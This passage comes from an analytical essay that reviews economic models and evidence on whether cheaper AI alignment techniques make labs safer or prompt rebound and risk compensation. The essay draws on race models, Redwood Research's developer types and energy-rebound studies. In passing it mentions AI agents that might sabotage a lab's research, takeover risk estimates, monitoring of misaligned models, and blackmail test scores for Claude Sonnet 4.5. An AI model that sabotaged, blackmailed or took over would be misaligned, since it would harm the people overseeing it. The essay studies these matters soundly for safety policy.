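The firm in Tsoy's formula is a lab's customer, and the lab is the provider of the language model. The lab does its own safety work first, then bargains with each customer over fees. The customers then add whatever further safety work they want. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, the lab loses nothing directly from accidents, but it can charge more for a safer language model.

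The formula for *k* gives the total protection a customer wants, and the customer supplies whatever part of it the lab doesn't. If the customer wants 10 units, they add 7 when the lab supplies 3, and 4 when the lab supplies 6. The lab's work crowds out the customer's, but the total stays at 10. If the lab supplies more than 10, the customer adds nothing and the total rises above 10. This result depends on customers knowing how much the lab has done. Customers who overestimated it would add too little themselves.

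How the lab responds when its own price falls depends on whether its customers are still doing safety work. While they are, each unit of protection from the lab saves a customer *λ*, and the lab recovers part of this saving in fees. It is in effect selling a substitute for the customers' own work. Its amount of work is proportional to

(*λ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1−*ρ*))

where *λ*ₚ is the lab's price and *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the lab's general training carries over to a customer's particular task. If *ρ* is 0.5 and only the lab's price halves, the lab does four times as much work and spends twice as much. That is backfire, but it makes no one safer. In the example, the lab's contribution rises from 3 units of protection to 6, the customer's falls from 7 to 4, and the total is still 10.

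If the price of alignment work halves for both the lab and its customers, as it might when someone publishes a better technique, the lab does the same amount of work for half the money, and the customers do all the additional work.

Once the lab has taken over all the safety work from its customers, the only benefit of doing more is to prevent more accidents. That benefit has diminishing returns, so the lab responds less to a lower price. With *ρ* and *β* both at 0.5, halving the lab's price at this stage raises its safety work by 74 percent and lowers its spending on that work by 13 percent.

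Tsoy expects that if several providers compete and customers find it costly to switch, fees would fall but the amounts of safety work would stay the same. The model applies better to bad advice from chatbots than to dangers inside a lab, because customers can't make up for safety work the lab doesn't do when its own agents might sabotage its research.

### Measures that a lab adopts whole or not at all

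The curves so far assume that a lab can always buy a little more or less safety work. But some measures are all-or-nothing. For example, a lab either lets outside testers delay a release or doesn't, and it either keeps or gives up a promising training method that is hard to align.

Suppose such a measure is worth 8 to a lab. At a price of 10, the lab doesn't adopt it and spends nothing. At 5, the lab adopts it and spends 5, and at 2.5, it spends 2.5. So as the price drops, spending rises from zero and then falls. The usual formula for rebound doesn't work for the first price drop, because a lab that was spending nothing couldn't expect to save anything.

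A large fall in price may make several of a lab's possible alignment measures worth adopting at once. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) hypothesises a similar effect for automated checking in organisations. Jev, named after Jevons, is TypeSafe AI's model for quick, cheap decisions. If checks became cheap enough, Hill suggests, a firm that used to check 10 percent of its transactions might check all of them, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. Checking every transaction would take ten times as many checks, so total spending on them would rise if the price per check fell by less than 90 percent.

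Hill presents no evidence that this has happened and gives several reasons why it might not. The organisation may have little use for more checks, or may not trust the automated evaluator. The automated check may also be only a small part of the total cost, since someone has to prepare the evidence and review the doubtful cases. If the check costs $1 and the human work costs $4, halving the price of the check lowers the total by only 10 percent.

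Additional checks may also provide less information than the same number of independent checks would. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### When capability research becomes cheaper too

When a lab is short of compute, alignment work uses chips it could have used for something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute between capability research (50 percent in the reference case), safety research (5 percent) and customers (45 percent). Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded what it had available.

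Suppose a piece of alignment work takes 10 machine hours, and each hour would be worth $3 if the lab used it for capability research. The alignment work then costs the lab $30 in lost research. A new technique cuts the time to 5 hours. Meanwhile, AI agents make capability research three times as productive, so each hour is now worth $9. The alignment work now costs $45, 50% more than before, even though it takes half the machine time. A profit-maximising lab may therefore do less of it.

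But more capable models may also bring in more customers, which gives the lab more to lose from accidents and so more reason to do safety work. In Tsoy's formula, this raises *A*, while the higher value of compute raises *λ*. Only their ratio matters, so if both triple, the amount of safety work stays the same.

Even a lab that does much more safety work can end up less safe if its models improve fast enough. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rival labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster. In one example, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to it, but better performance also makes safety harder to achieve, so that a 1 percent rise in performance lowers safety by about *θ* percent.

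Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a lab buys four times as much for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would double its safety too, but the better performance reduces that gain.

| *θ* | Safety after the lab quadruples both kinds of compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% |
| 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Down 29% |

For identical rivals, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely only if *θ* is greater than the safety exponent divided by the performance exponent, which is 1 in this example. They solved the model for many combinations of values but did not prove the result in general. They also note that there is much less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does, so no one can say with confidence which row of the table applies. Their result assumes that compute becomes cheaper for every purpose.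 A technique that makes only alignment cheaper is more favorable for safety because it lowers the price of safety relative to performance.

A lab may still put the savings from cheaper safety work into capability research. Gan's reference case suggests that the direct effect would be small. In that case, the lab needs 18 months to progress from an automated programmer to an AI that outperforms top experts, and its research speed grows with the square root of its compute. If safety work needed half as much compute and the lab moved the freed 2.5 percent of its compute to capability research, the research would go about 2.5 percent faster and the lab would finish about eight days sooner. The gain is small because safety work used only 5 percent of the compute. The time saved could matter more, because a lab that used cheaper testing to release each model a month earlier would gain more than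 eight days from a single release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

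### Which rule fits real labs

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes a distinction similar to Christiano's between reducing the alignment tax and getting developers to accept it. Better safety techniques give a developer more safety for each bit of usefulness it gives up, while a larger safety budget means it is willing to give up more usefulness. This budget covers more than alignment spending, and could include slowing all of the developer's work by 20 percent or not releasing a model.

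In Tsoy's formula, a better technique lowers *λ*, and a developer that cares more about harm behaves as if *A* were higher. Halving *λ* increases safety work by as much as doubling *A* does, which is 59 percent if *β* is 0.5. But halving *λ* reduces safety spending by 21 percent, while doubling *A* raises it by 59 percent. Two labs can therefore increase their safety work by the same amount while one spends less on it and the other spends more.

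Redwood Research considers several kinds of developer, which correspond fairly well to the three decision rules. A rushed but reasonable developer shares the beliefs and values of people who worry about AI risk, but it cannot simply stop. It may have a competitor a year behind and think being overtaken would be disastrous. It therefore weighs the danger from its own AI against the danger of falling behind. This is like maximising profit, except that the goal is to avoid catastrophe, so its response to cheaper alignment depends on the shape of the returns.

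Redwood Research argues that this developer should spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, because each further gain in speed is worth less to it. The developer would then return to safety work some of the savings it had moved into capability research. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because capability advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

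The second kind of developer cares much less about the risk, but has to listen to some people who care more, such as valuable employees who might quit. In the simplest case, it sets a fixed budget for safety measures and lets those people choose them. If each measure costs half as much, they can ask for twice as many. The same goes for a small group of safety-minded staff who put measures in place themselves, though their budget may be mostly their own time and their colleagues' patience.

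The third kind of developer acts under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, whose priorities differ from those of people worried about catastrophe. It does whatever satisfies them at the least cost. If they demand a particular test and the test becomes cheaper, the developer runs the same test and saves money, as it would under a fixed standard. If they have never heard of a technique or cannot check whether the developer uses it, halving its price may not lead the developer to do any more alignment work.

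A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would, in principle, give such a developer a reason to look for the most effective techniques. Redwood Research thinks such a limit is unlikely to work. It expects AI companies to run takeover risks of perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks governments that believed those figures would take much more drastic action than negotiating the limit. If a company showed that it met the limit, Redwood Research would almost certainly suspect that the risk assessment was wrong.

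This account is based on judgement and on conversations with people at AI companies, not on data about what labs chose when prices changed. Labs probably mix these rules. One lab might run required tests to a fixed standard, give its alignment researchers a fixed share of compute, and use sales to decide how cautious its chatbot should be. A cheaper technique would then affect each department differently.

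Redwood Research expects both efficient and inefficient trade-offs as dangerous AI develops, and thinks the third kind of pressure is plausibly more important than simple bargaining with concerned staff. The essay still argues that a few people inside the companies could noticeably reduce the risk with cheap techniques, but it describes a shift in preference from that approach towards pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety.

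## When greater safety leads labs to take more risk: models and an experiment

In Tsoy's formula, a cheaper safety technique never makes the firm's product more dangerous, because the firm keeps selling the same product. If a lab can also choose how capable a system to release, risk compensation may cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even leave the system less safe than before. Competition tends to strengthen risk compensation, but a lab with no rivals also has a reason to take more risk.

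### A lab with no rivals

Suppose a lab is deciding how capable a system to deploy. Call the capability *C* and the amount of useful safety work behind the system *S*, so that a better or cheaper alignment technique means a larger *S*. To keep crowding out separate, suppose also that people outside the lab do all the safety work, and the lab chooses only *C*. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not. The probability that it does not, or the chance of survival, is

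e^(−*C*/*S*)

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on a world without its AI. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

As capability increases, the payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab stops where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it deploys nothing. Otherwise, substituting this choice into the first formula gives a chance of survival of e^(*k*/*S* − 1), which falls as *S* rises whenever *k* is positive.

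When *k* = 1, a lab that does 2 units of safety work deploys a system with a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If the lab doubled its safety work and deployed the same system, the chance would rise to 78 percent. But with 4 units of safety work, the lab prefers a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. Measured in survival, the rebound is almost 180 percent.

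The lab is better off by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9 because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up.

The perverse result arises because safety work, *S*, lets a lab have more capability, *C*, at the same risk. Risk depends only on the ratio of *C* to *S*, so a lab with twice the safety work can have twice the capability without added risk. When one good becomes cheaper, a shopper may buy more of it and less of a good it can partly replace. Similarly, the lab here chooses so much more capability that its chance of survival falls.

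The effect of safety work on the chance of survival depends on *k*. A lab with *k* = 0 thinks a world without its AI is as bad as a catastrophe, and it accepts a 37 percent chance of survival however much safety work there is. If *k* is negative, more safety work raises the chance of survival. If *k* = 1, more safety work lowers it, even though this lab is the most cautious of these. The lab prefers a world without its AI to a catastrophe, so it holds back when AI is dangerous, but the value of that world shrinks in comparison with what a very capable system could bring.

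### When the lab cannot build anything more capable

The model sets no upper limit on capability. In practice, a lab's chips and methods limit what it can build at any one time. The table shows what happens if the lab cannot build a system with a capability above 2.

| Safety work | Capability without a limit | Chance of survival | Capability with a limit of 2 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
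| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 2 | 78% |

Up to 3 units of safety work, the lab limits what it deploys because it fears a catastrophe, and each safety improvement lets it deploy a better system. Beyond 3 units, it already deploys the best system it can build, so more safety work only makes a catastrophe less likely.

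The turn is unrealistically sharp. The last bit of capability a lab can get from its chips probably adds little to its payoff, so a lab that cares at all about risk will stop slightly short of the limit and move closer to it as safety improves. Some compensation remains, but it is small compared with the gain.

The effect of better alignment therefore depends largely on whether labs are holding back. If a lab would release its best model at once, whatever its alignment team found, it is already at its limit, and better alignment can only help. A lab that keeps a model back until its safeguards improve is below its limit, so it can respond to better alignment by taking more risk. If future systems offer much larger benefits but also carry a serious risk of catastrophe, more labs may hold models back, and compensation would then be stronger than it is now.

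### How much the other assumptions matter

The fall from 61 to 47 percent also depends on the formula for risk. Suppose danger grows with the square of capability, so that the chance of survival is e^(−(*C*/*S*)²). Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 then still lowers survival, but only from 78 to 70 percent. The drop is about half as large because each further step in capability is more dangerous than the one before.

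This effect disappears if the safety work reduces a risk that does not grow with capability. Suppose any deployed system, however weak, carries an extra 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With 2 units of safety work, the lab still chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 55 percent. If researchers halve the extra risk, the lab has no reason to change its choice, and the chance of survival rises to 58 percent. When the lab chooses *C*, it considers how much risk the next bit of capability would add, and this kind of safety work does not change that.

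A lab that is undecided about deploying at all is an exception. With an extra risk of 20 percent, the same lab would rather have no AI, so the chance of survival is 100 percent. Cutting the extra risk to 10 percent makes deployment worthwhile, which lowers the chance of survival to 55 percent.

A technique may also look better than it is. If a lab believes that its safety work has doubled from 2 units to 4 when it hasn't, the lab deploys a capability of 3 and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 22 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on the blackmail tests could have encouraged such a belief. If the safety work did double but the lab failed to notice, the chance of survival would rise to 78 percent, because the lab would not deploy more capability in response.

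Finally, labs in the model respond immediately to greater safety. In practice, a lab that has already trained its next AI system cannot quickly make it more capable, and in the meantime a new alignment technique makes that system safer. Risk compensation may come one or two systems later, when it would be hard to trace to the technique.

### Rivals and the safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added competition in a 2022 working paper. In their safety-performance tradeoff model, each company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer. Each company can then keep its performance the same and take the extra safety, or trade some of that safety for more performance to try to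 beat its rivals.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to build an interactive version of the model, describes a case in which a cheap alignment breakthrough reaches every company and government. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before because competition has offset the entire safety gain.

An example with made-up payoffs shows how this can happen. Two labs compete, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 1. The chance of survival is again e^(−*C*/*S*), with *C* now the average capability of the two labs. Each lab does best by choosing a capability of *S*/2. Doubling safety work from 2 units to 4 therefore raises each lab's capability from 1 to 2, and the chance of survival stays at 61 percent.

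Neither lab has gained anything, since each still has an even chance of winning. Both would have preferred an agreement to stay at 1, which would have given them a 78 percent chance of survival. But if one lab stays at 1, the other gains by moving ahead.

Now both labs are limited to a capability of 2. If safety work doubles again to 8 units, each lab would want a capability of 4 but can't build it, and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent. Trager and colleagues call this limit the performance boundary, the point at which higher performance becomes prohibitively expensive. In their model, the first improvements in alignment may not raise total safety, but total safety rises once the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

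Modeling Cooperation concludes from this that alignment research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. Somewhat careful companies are below it, so a small improvement may only encourage them to take more risk.

An increase in total risk is much harder to produce. It requires both a technique that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. The one-lab model produced it easily because that model assumes the technique works equally well at every level and sets no limit on capability. Alignment techniques rarely work equally well at every level. If more capable models need new techniques, as Leike expected, a lab can't rely on today's technique to make a far more powerful model safe.

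However, Trager's model leaves out the possibility that alignment research itself moves the boundary by raising the best performance companies can reach. Training with human feedback made InstructGPT more useful as well as better behaved, so it probably moved the boundary too. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in such cases, though less than when companies are far below the boundary.

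### Cheaper inputs, more firms and more productive safety work

A cheaper alignment technique makes safety work more productive, but most models of AI races vary something else. Jensen and colleagues, for example, vary the price of compute, whether labs use it for safety or anything else. They study identical labs that all pay the same price, and also discounts for a single lab. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety.

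Jensen and colleagues find that giving the discount to the more careful lab usually increases safety when the labs differ greatly in how hard they think safety is, at least if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A discount for a lab that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms, the size of the market and each firm's resources. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so the risk of catastrophe rises. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Dziuda, one of the three economists, gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work.

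The same economists find that extra resources can make a race safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then afford both more safety work and more speed. The savings from a cheaper alignment technique are extra resources too, so they could plausibly do the same. But the technique also changes how much safety a lab gets per dollar, and the main results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not cover that change.

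The equations of Jensen and colleagues can be used to study it, although they did not do so themselves. In their model, a lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are

*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

where *X* is the compute it spends on safety, *p* is its performance and *A* is the productivity of its safety work. They let labs hold different beliefs about *A* but do not ask how labs respond when *A* itself rises.

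Consider two identical labs for which safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and let *θ* = 1. Each lab wins with a probability equal to its share of total performance, and a disaster at either lab destroys the prize. In equilibrium, neither lab can gain by moving compute between safety and performance or by buying more or less of it. Those conditions reduce to

*s*²(*s* − 1) = 2*A*²

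Suppose *A* doubles from 10 to 20. Because of the square root, a lab now needs a quarter as much compute for the same safety.

| | Before | After, if spending stays the same | After both labs adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab's safety spending, as a share of the prize | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Each lab's performance spending, as a share of the prize | 6.7% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Each lab's odds of avoiding a disaster | 6.2 to 1 | 12.4 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
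| Chance of a disaster at either lab | 26% | 14% | 18% |

Each lab cuts its safety spending by a quarter and raises its performance spending by about the same proportion. Its alignment work still triples, measured by the compute that work would have taken before the improvement. The remaining risk falls from 26 to 18 percent. It would have fallen to 14 percent if the labs had not changed their spending, so their response cancels about 31 percent of the reduction.

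In this example, spending falls, work done rises, and the remaining risk falls. The 31 percent figure follows from the chosen values and is not an estimate for real labs.

### A race in which waiting buys safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the productivity of safety work. It extends Gan's single-lab model to three labs racing from an automated programmer to an AI that outperforms top experts. Gan calls this stretch the takeoff period. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, while the safety share stays at 5 percent. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

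A lab will delay by another month only if this lowers the danger enough. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk over the whole period. Labs that set a common speed to maximise their joint payoff require a reduction of 0.25 percent, which makes up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent. It has a third of the stake, so it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and this raises the requirement to 0.75 percent. The remaining 7.5 percentage points come from the commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early.

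Gan then changes how much safety knowledge the labs gain in a month.

| Safety knowledge gained per month, relative to the reference case | Compute that racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if they put in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 59% | 51% |
| 2 | 95% | 44% | 32% |

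From the reference case upwards, the labs respond to more productive safety work by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. The chance of catastrophe still falls a lot, partly because the labs can put at most 95 percent of their compute into capability research, a limit they have reached in the last row.

The first two rows show the opposite response. When safety work is unproductive, the labs race as fast as they can, because they would learn too little from waiting a month to justify the delay. Raising the productivity of safety work from 0.75 to 1 makes waiting worthwhile, and they cut capability research from 95 to 50 percent. If they had stayed at 95 percent, the improvement would have lowered the chance of catastrophe from 89 to about 81 percent. Because they also slow down, it falls to 75 percent.

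When safety work is more productive, each month of delay removes a larger share of the danger ahead, which is a reason to wait. But there is also less danger left to remove, so a lab gains less by waiting. The first effect is stronger when safety work is unproductive, but the second overtakes it as productivity rises.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs put half of their compute into capability research. A more serious limitation for the present question is that the model fixes the safety share, so labs can't respond to better safety work by doing less of it, as they do in the example based on Jensen and colleagues. If they could, they might offset more of the safety gain. Forcing every lab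 to do more safety work also leads them to speed up. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent.

### When firms pace themselves

Rivals may also hold back together if each believes that the others will. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this is possible without a government to enforce it. In its model, two firms each choose a speed of advance between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and other preparations, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but if either goes beyond it, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

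A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever the leading firm is beyond the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. They can pace themselves by advancing together at speed *g*, which is safe, or they can race.

When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *λ* is smaller than this, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them, and they cannot sustain pacing.

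If a firm's rival is going to race whatever happens, the firm would give up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth by slowing down to the speed of the threshold. If *λ* is larger than that, the firm gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival does not, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. When *λ* is between the two values, the firms may both pace or both race, because each does what it expects the other to do.

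The table applies these conditions with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1.

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Risk beyond the threshold (*λ*) | Range of *λ* in which both outcomes are possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 to 1 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Racing or pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that can advance quickly and safely gain less by racing. Lower risk favours racing because it gives firms less reason to hold back. Cheaper alignment could raise *g* by helping researchers prepare sooner for the next generation of models. It could also lower *λ* by making an accident less likely once a lab has gone beyond what researchers know how to align, as better monitoring of a misaligned model might. A technique that does both may not change whether the firms race or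 pace, as in the last row.

In the first row, the firms may settle on pacing and face no risk at all. If a new technique halves *λ*, they race, and the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 36 percent. If they had already been racing, the same technique would have lowered that chance from 59 to 36 percent. Whether the technique reduces risk depends on whether the firms were holding back before, much as in the one-lab model.

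Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given. Their firms cannot pay to move the threshold, so the model covers how labs might respond to alignment research but not how much of it they would do. It also assumes that firms cannot hide their progress, which makes pacing easier. In a version where firms can keep new AI models secret until deployment, a longer delay before deployment gives a cheating firm more time to build a lead. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing collapses once that delay is long enough.

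### An experiment with 338 people

Economists have studied risk-taking in contests for decades, but few experiments resemble an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. They analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

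In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

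| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices from the second round on | Approximate average chance of a setback for a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 6% |

The last column multiplies the first two. It is approximate because winners chose Unsafe somewhat more often than losers.

People did not play safer with a maximum of 90 percent than with a maximum of 60 percent, although the researchers had preregistered the prediction that they would. A player's general taste for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. Full risk compensation would have required players with a maximum of 60 percent to choose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time, so that they faced the same risk as players with a maximum of 90 percent, but they chose it no more often than those players did.

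Players with a maximum risk of 10 percent did choose Unsafe more often, but this offset only about 3 percent of the reduction in risk. It could not have offset much more, because a player who chose Unsafe every time would still have faced only a 10 percent risk. The rules therefore imposed something like a performance boundary. The groups also differed in ways that weaken the comparison. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

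The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. The strongest pattern in that analysis is how players responded to their rival's choices. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the preregistered regression, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after a round in which both had played Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction.

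If labs copy one another's risk-taking, as the players in this experiment seem to have done, a cheaper alignment technique could affect more than the lab that adopts it. If that lab used the technique to play safe, its rivals could more easily do the same, but if it used the technique to speed up, it would lead them to speed up too. The experiment is a poor guide to how strong this effect is among companies, because the players were anonymous strangers competing for small sums of money. It also left out the shared catastrophe that gives firms in the models a reason for restraint, since a setback harmed only the winner.

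Most importantly, Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what a player gave up by choosing Safe, which was always half a step and the same amount of money. Cheaper alignment would correspond to a Safe option that moves a player forward by, say, 1.25 steps instead of 1, and nobody has yet reported how people play that game.

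## Other industries: what happened when efficiency or safety became cheaper

Engineers have made cars more efficient, flying safer and smoke cheaper to clean, and economists have spent about fifty years measuring how people responded. How far their results apply to AI labs depends on why people wanted the thing that became cheaper. A lab often does alignment work to satisfy a rule or to prevent harm to other people, so its reasons are closer to those of a factory cleaning its smoke than to those of a driver buying fuel to get somewhere.

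### Fuel use after an efficiency gain

A more fuel-efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, so its owner may drive more. Economists call the fuel savings lost to this extra driving direct rebound. The term covers only extra use of the thing that became more efficient. If driving increases by 1 percent when its cost falls by 10 percent, the direct rebound is about 10 percent. Most studies estimate it from how much less people drive when fuel prices rise, rather than from actual changes in efficiency, and assume that a better engine would have the same effect in reverse.

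Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, selected the studies of petrol and electricity use they considered most reliable. These implied a direct rebound of 5 to 40 percent, mostly 5 to 25 percent. Over a longer period, people can also respond by buying another car or moving further from work. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies, gives an average rebound of 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run. Gillingham and colleagues trust the shorter-run figures more, because nearly all long-run estimates rest on strong statistical assumptions.

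With the money they save, households also buy other things that take energy to make or use. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,118 estimates from 43 household studies and found an average total rebound of 41 to 52 percent.

Demand for driving and electricity has price elasticities between −0.05 and −0.40. If labs responded to cheaper alignment in the same way, halving its price would raise alignment work by only 4 to 32 percent, and spending on it would fall by 34 to 48 percent. Tsoy's formula gives a larger increase in work, 59 percent, when *β* is 0.5.

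However, more efficient products usually differ in other ways too. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped people replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 percent in homes with a new refrigerator, and it rose in homes with a new air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been larger and the air conditioners quieter, and the subsidy left owners with more money. An alignment technique can also bring other benefits, as human feedback did for InstructGPT, and these give a lab a reason to use more of it whatever happens to its price.

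### Why economy-wide estimates are higher

Direct rebound doesn't include effects elsewhere in the economy. If enough cars become efficient, the oil price falls and people in other countries burn more oil. Cheaper energy may also help energy-intensive industries grow, as Jevons argued about coal. Estimates of economy-wide rebound are usually higher because they are meant to include these effects.

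Gillingham and colleagues did not expect the total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases. They roughly estimated 30 percentage points from households' own behaviour, 25 from lower energy prices and 5 from economic growth. The price effect alone cannot cause backfire, because energy prices fall only if people use less energy.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) found higher rebound in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. They reviewed 21 studies that simulate an entire economy with and without an efficiency gain, and the average rebound was 58 percent. Twelve studies that used other methods averaged 71 percent. Brockway and colleagues concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings.

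Three of the 12 studies found backfire, meaning rebound above 100 percent, as did a few of the simulations. One simulation put rebound at more than 130 percent for Scotland, while a similar one put it at about 30 percent for the whole UK. Most of the difference came from exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper Scottish power attracts many new buyers.

Some of the highest figures are hard to believe. One of the three studies above 100 percent had country results ranging from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia. The simulations also depend heavily on how easily the modellers assume businesses can replace labour and machinery with energy. Gillingham and colleagues' more basic objection is that although energy use and energy efficiency have both risen for a century, this doesn't show that one caused the other, because nobody can observe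 how much energy people would have used if efficiency had stayed the same. They found no convincing evidence of backfire.

Recent statistical work has tried to avoid this problem by looking for sudden drops in national energy use that changes in output and energy prices do not explain. Researchers treat such a drop as an efficiency gain and then follow energy use over the next few years. If it returns to its old path, the rebound is 100 percent. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) used this approach on American data and found a rebound close to 100 percent, with the savings gone within about three years. However, an unexplained drop may not be an efficiency gain. A mild winter would also lower energy use temporarily, and this method could mistake that for an efficiency gain with full rebound.

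Businesses resemble labs more than households do, but the evidence on them is even less settled. The UK's energy department (DESNZ) commissioned a review of 17 studies of industrial energy efficiency, *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026). According to the review, estimates of the rebound effect ranged from 1 percent to more than 200 percent, mainly because the studies used different methods. One family of models gave 1 to 25 percent, while statistical analyses gave 20 percent or more.

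A version of economy-wide rebound could also occur at AI labs. If labs put the money they save on alignment into capability research, and the next model needs more alignment work as a result, alignment spending would rise again, perhaps to its earlier level, without making anyone safer.

Planet Money suggests that backfire may have been more likely in Jevons's time than now, because Britain was industrialising so quickly. The AI industry is growing quickly too.

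### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Companies that offer language models to businesses usually charge by the token. In 2020, OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By early 2026, Google charged $0.10 for a model of similar or better quality, a 600-fold fall, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

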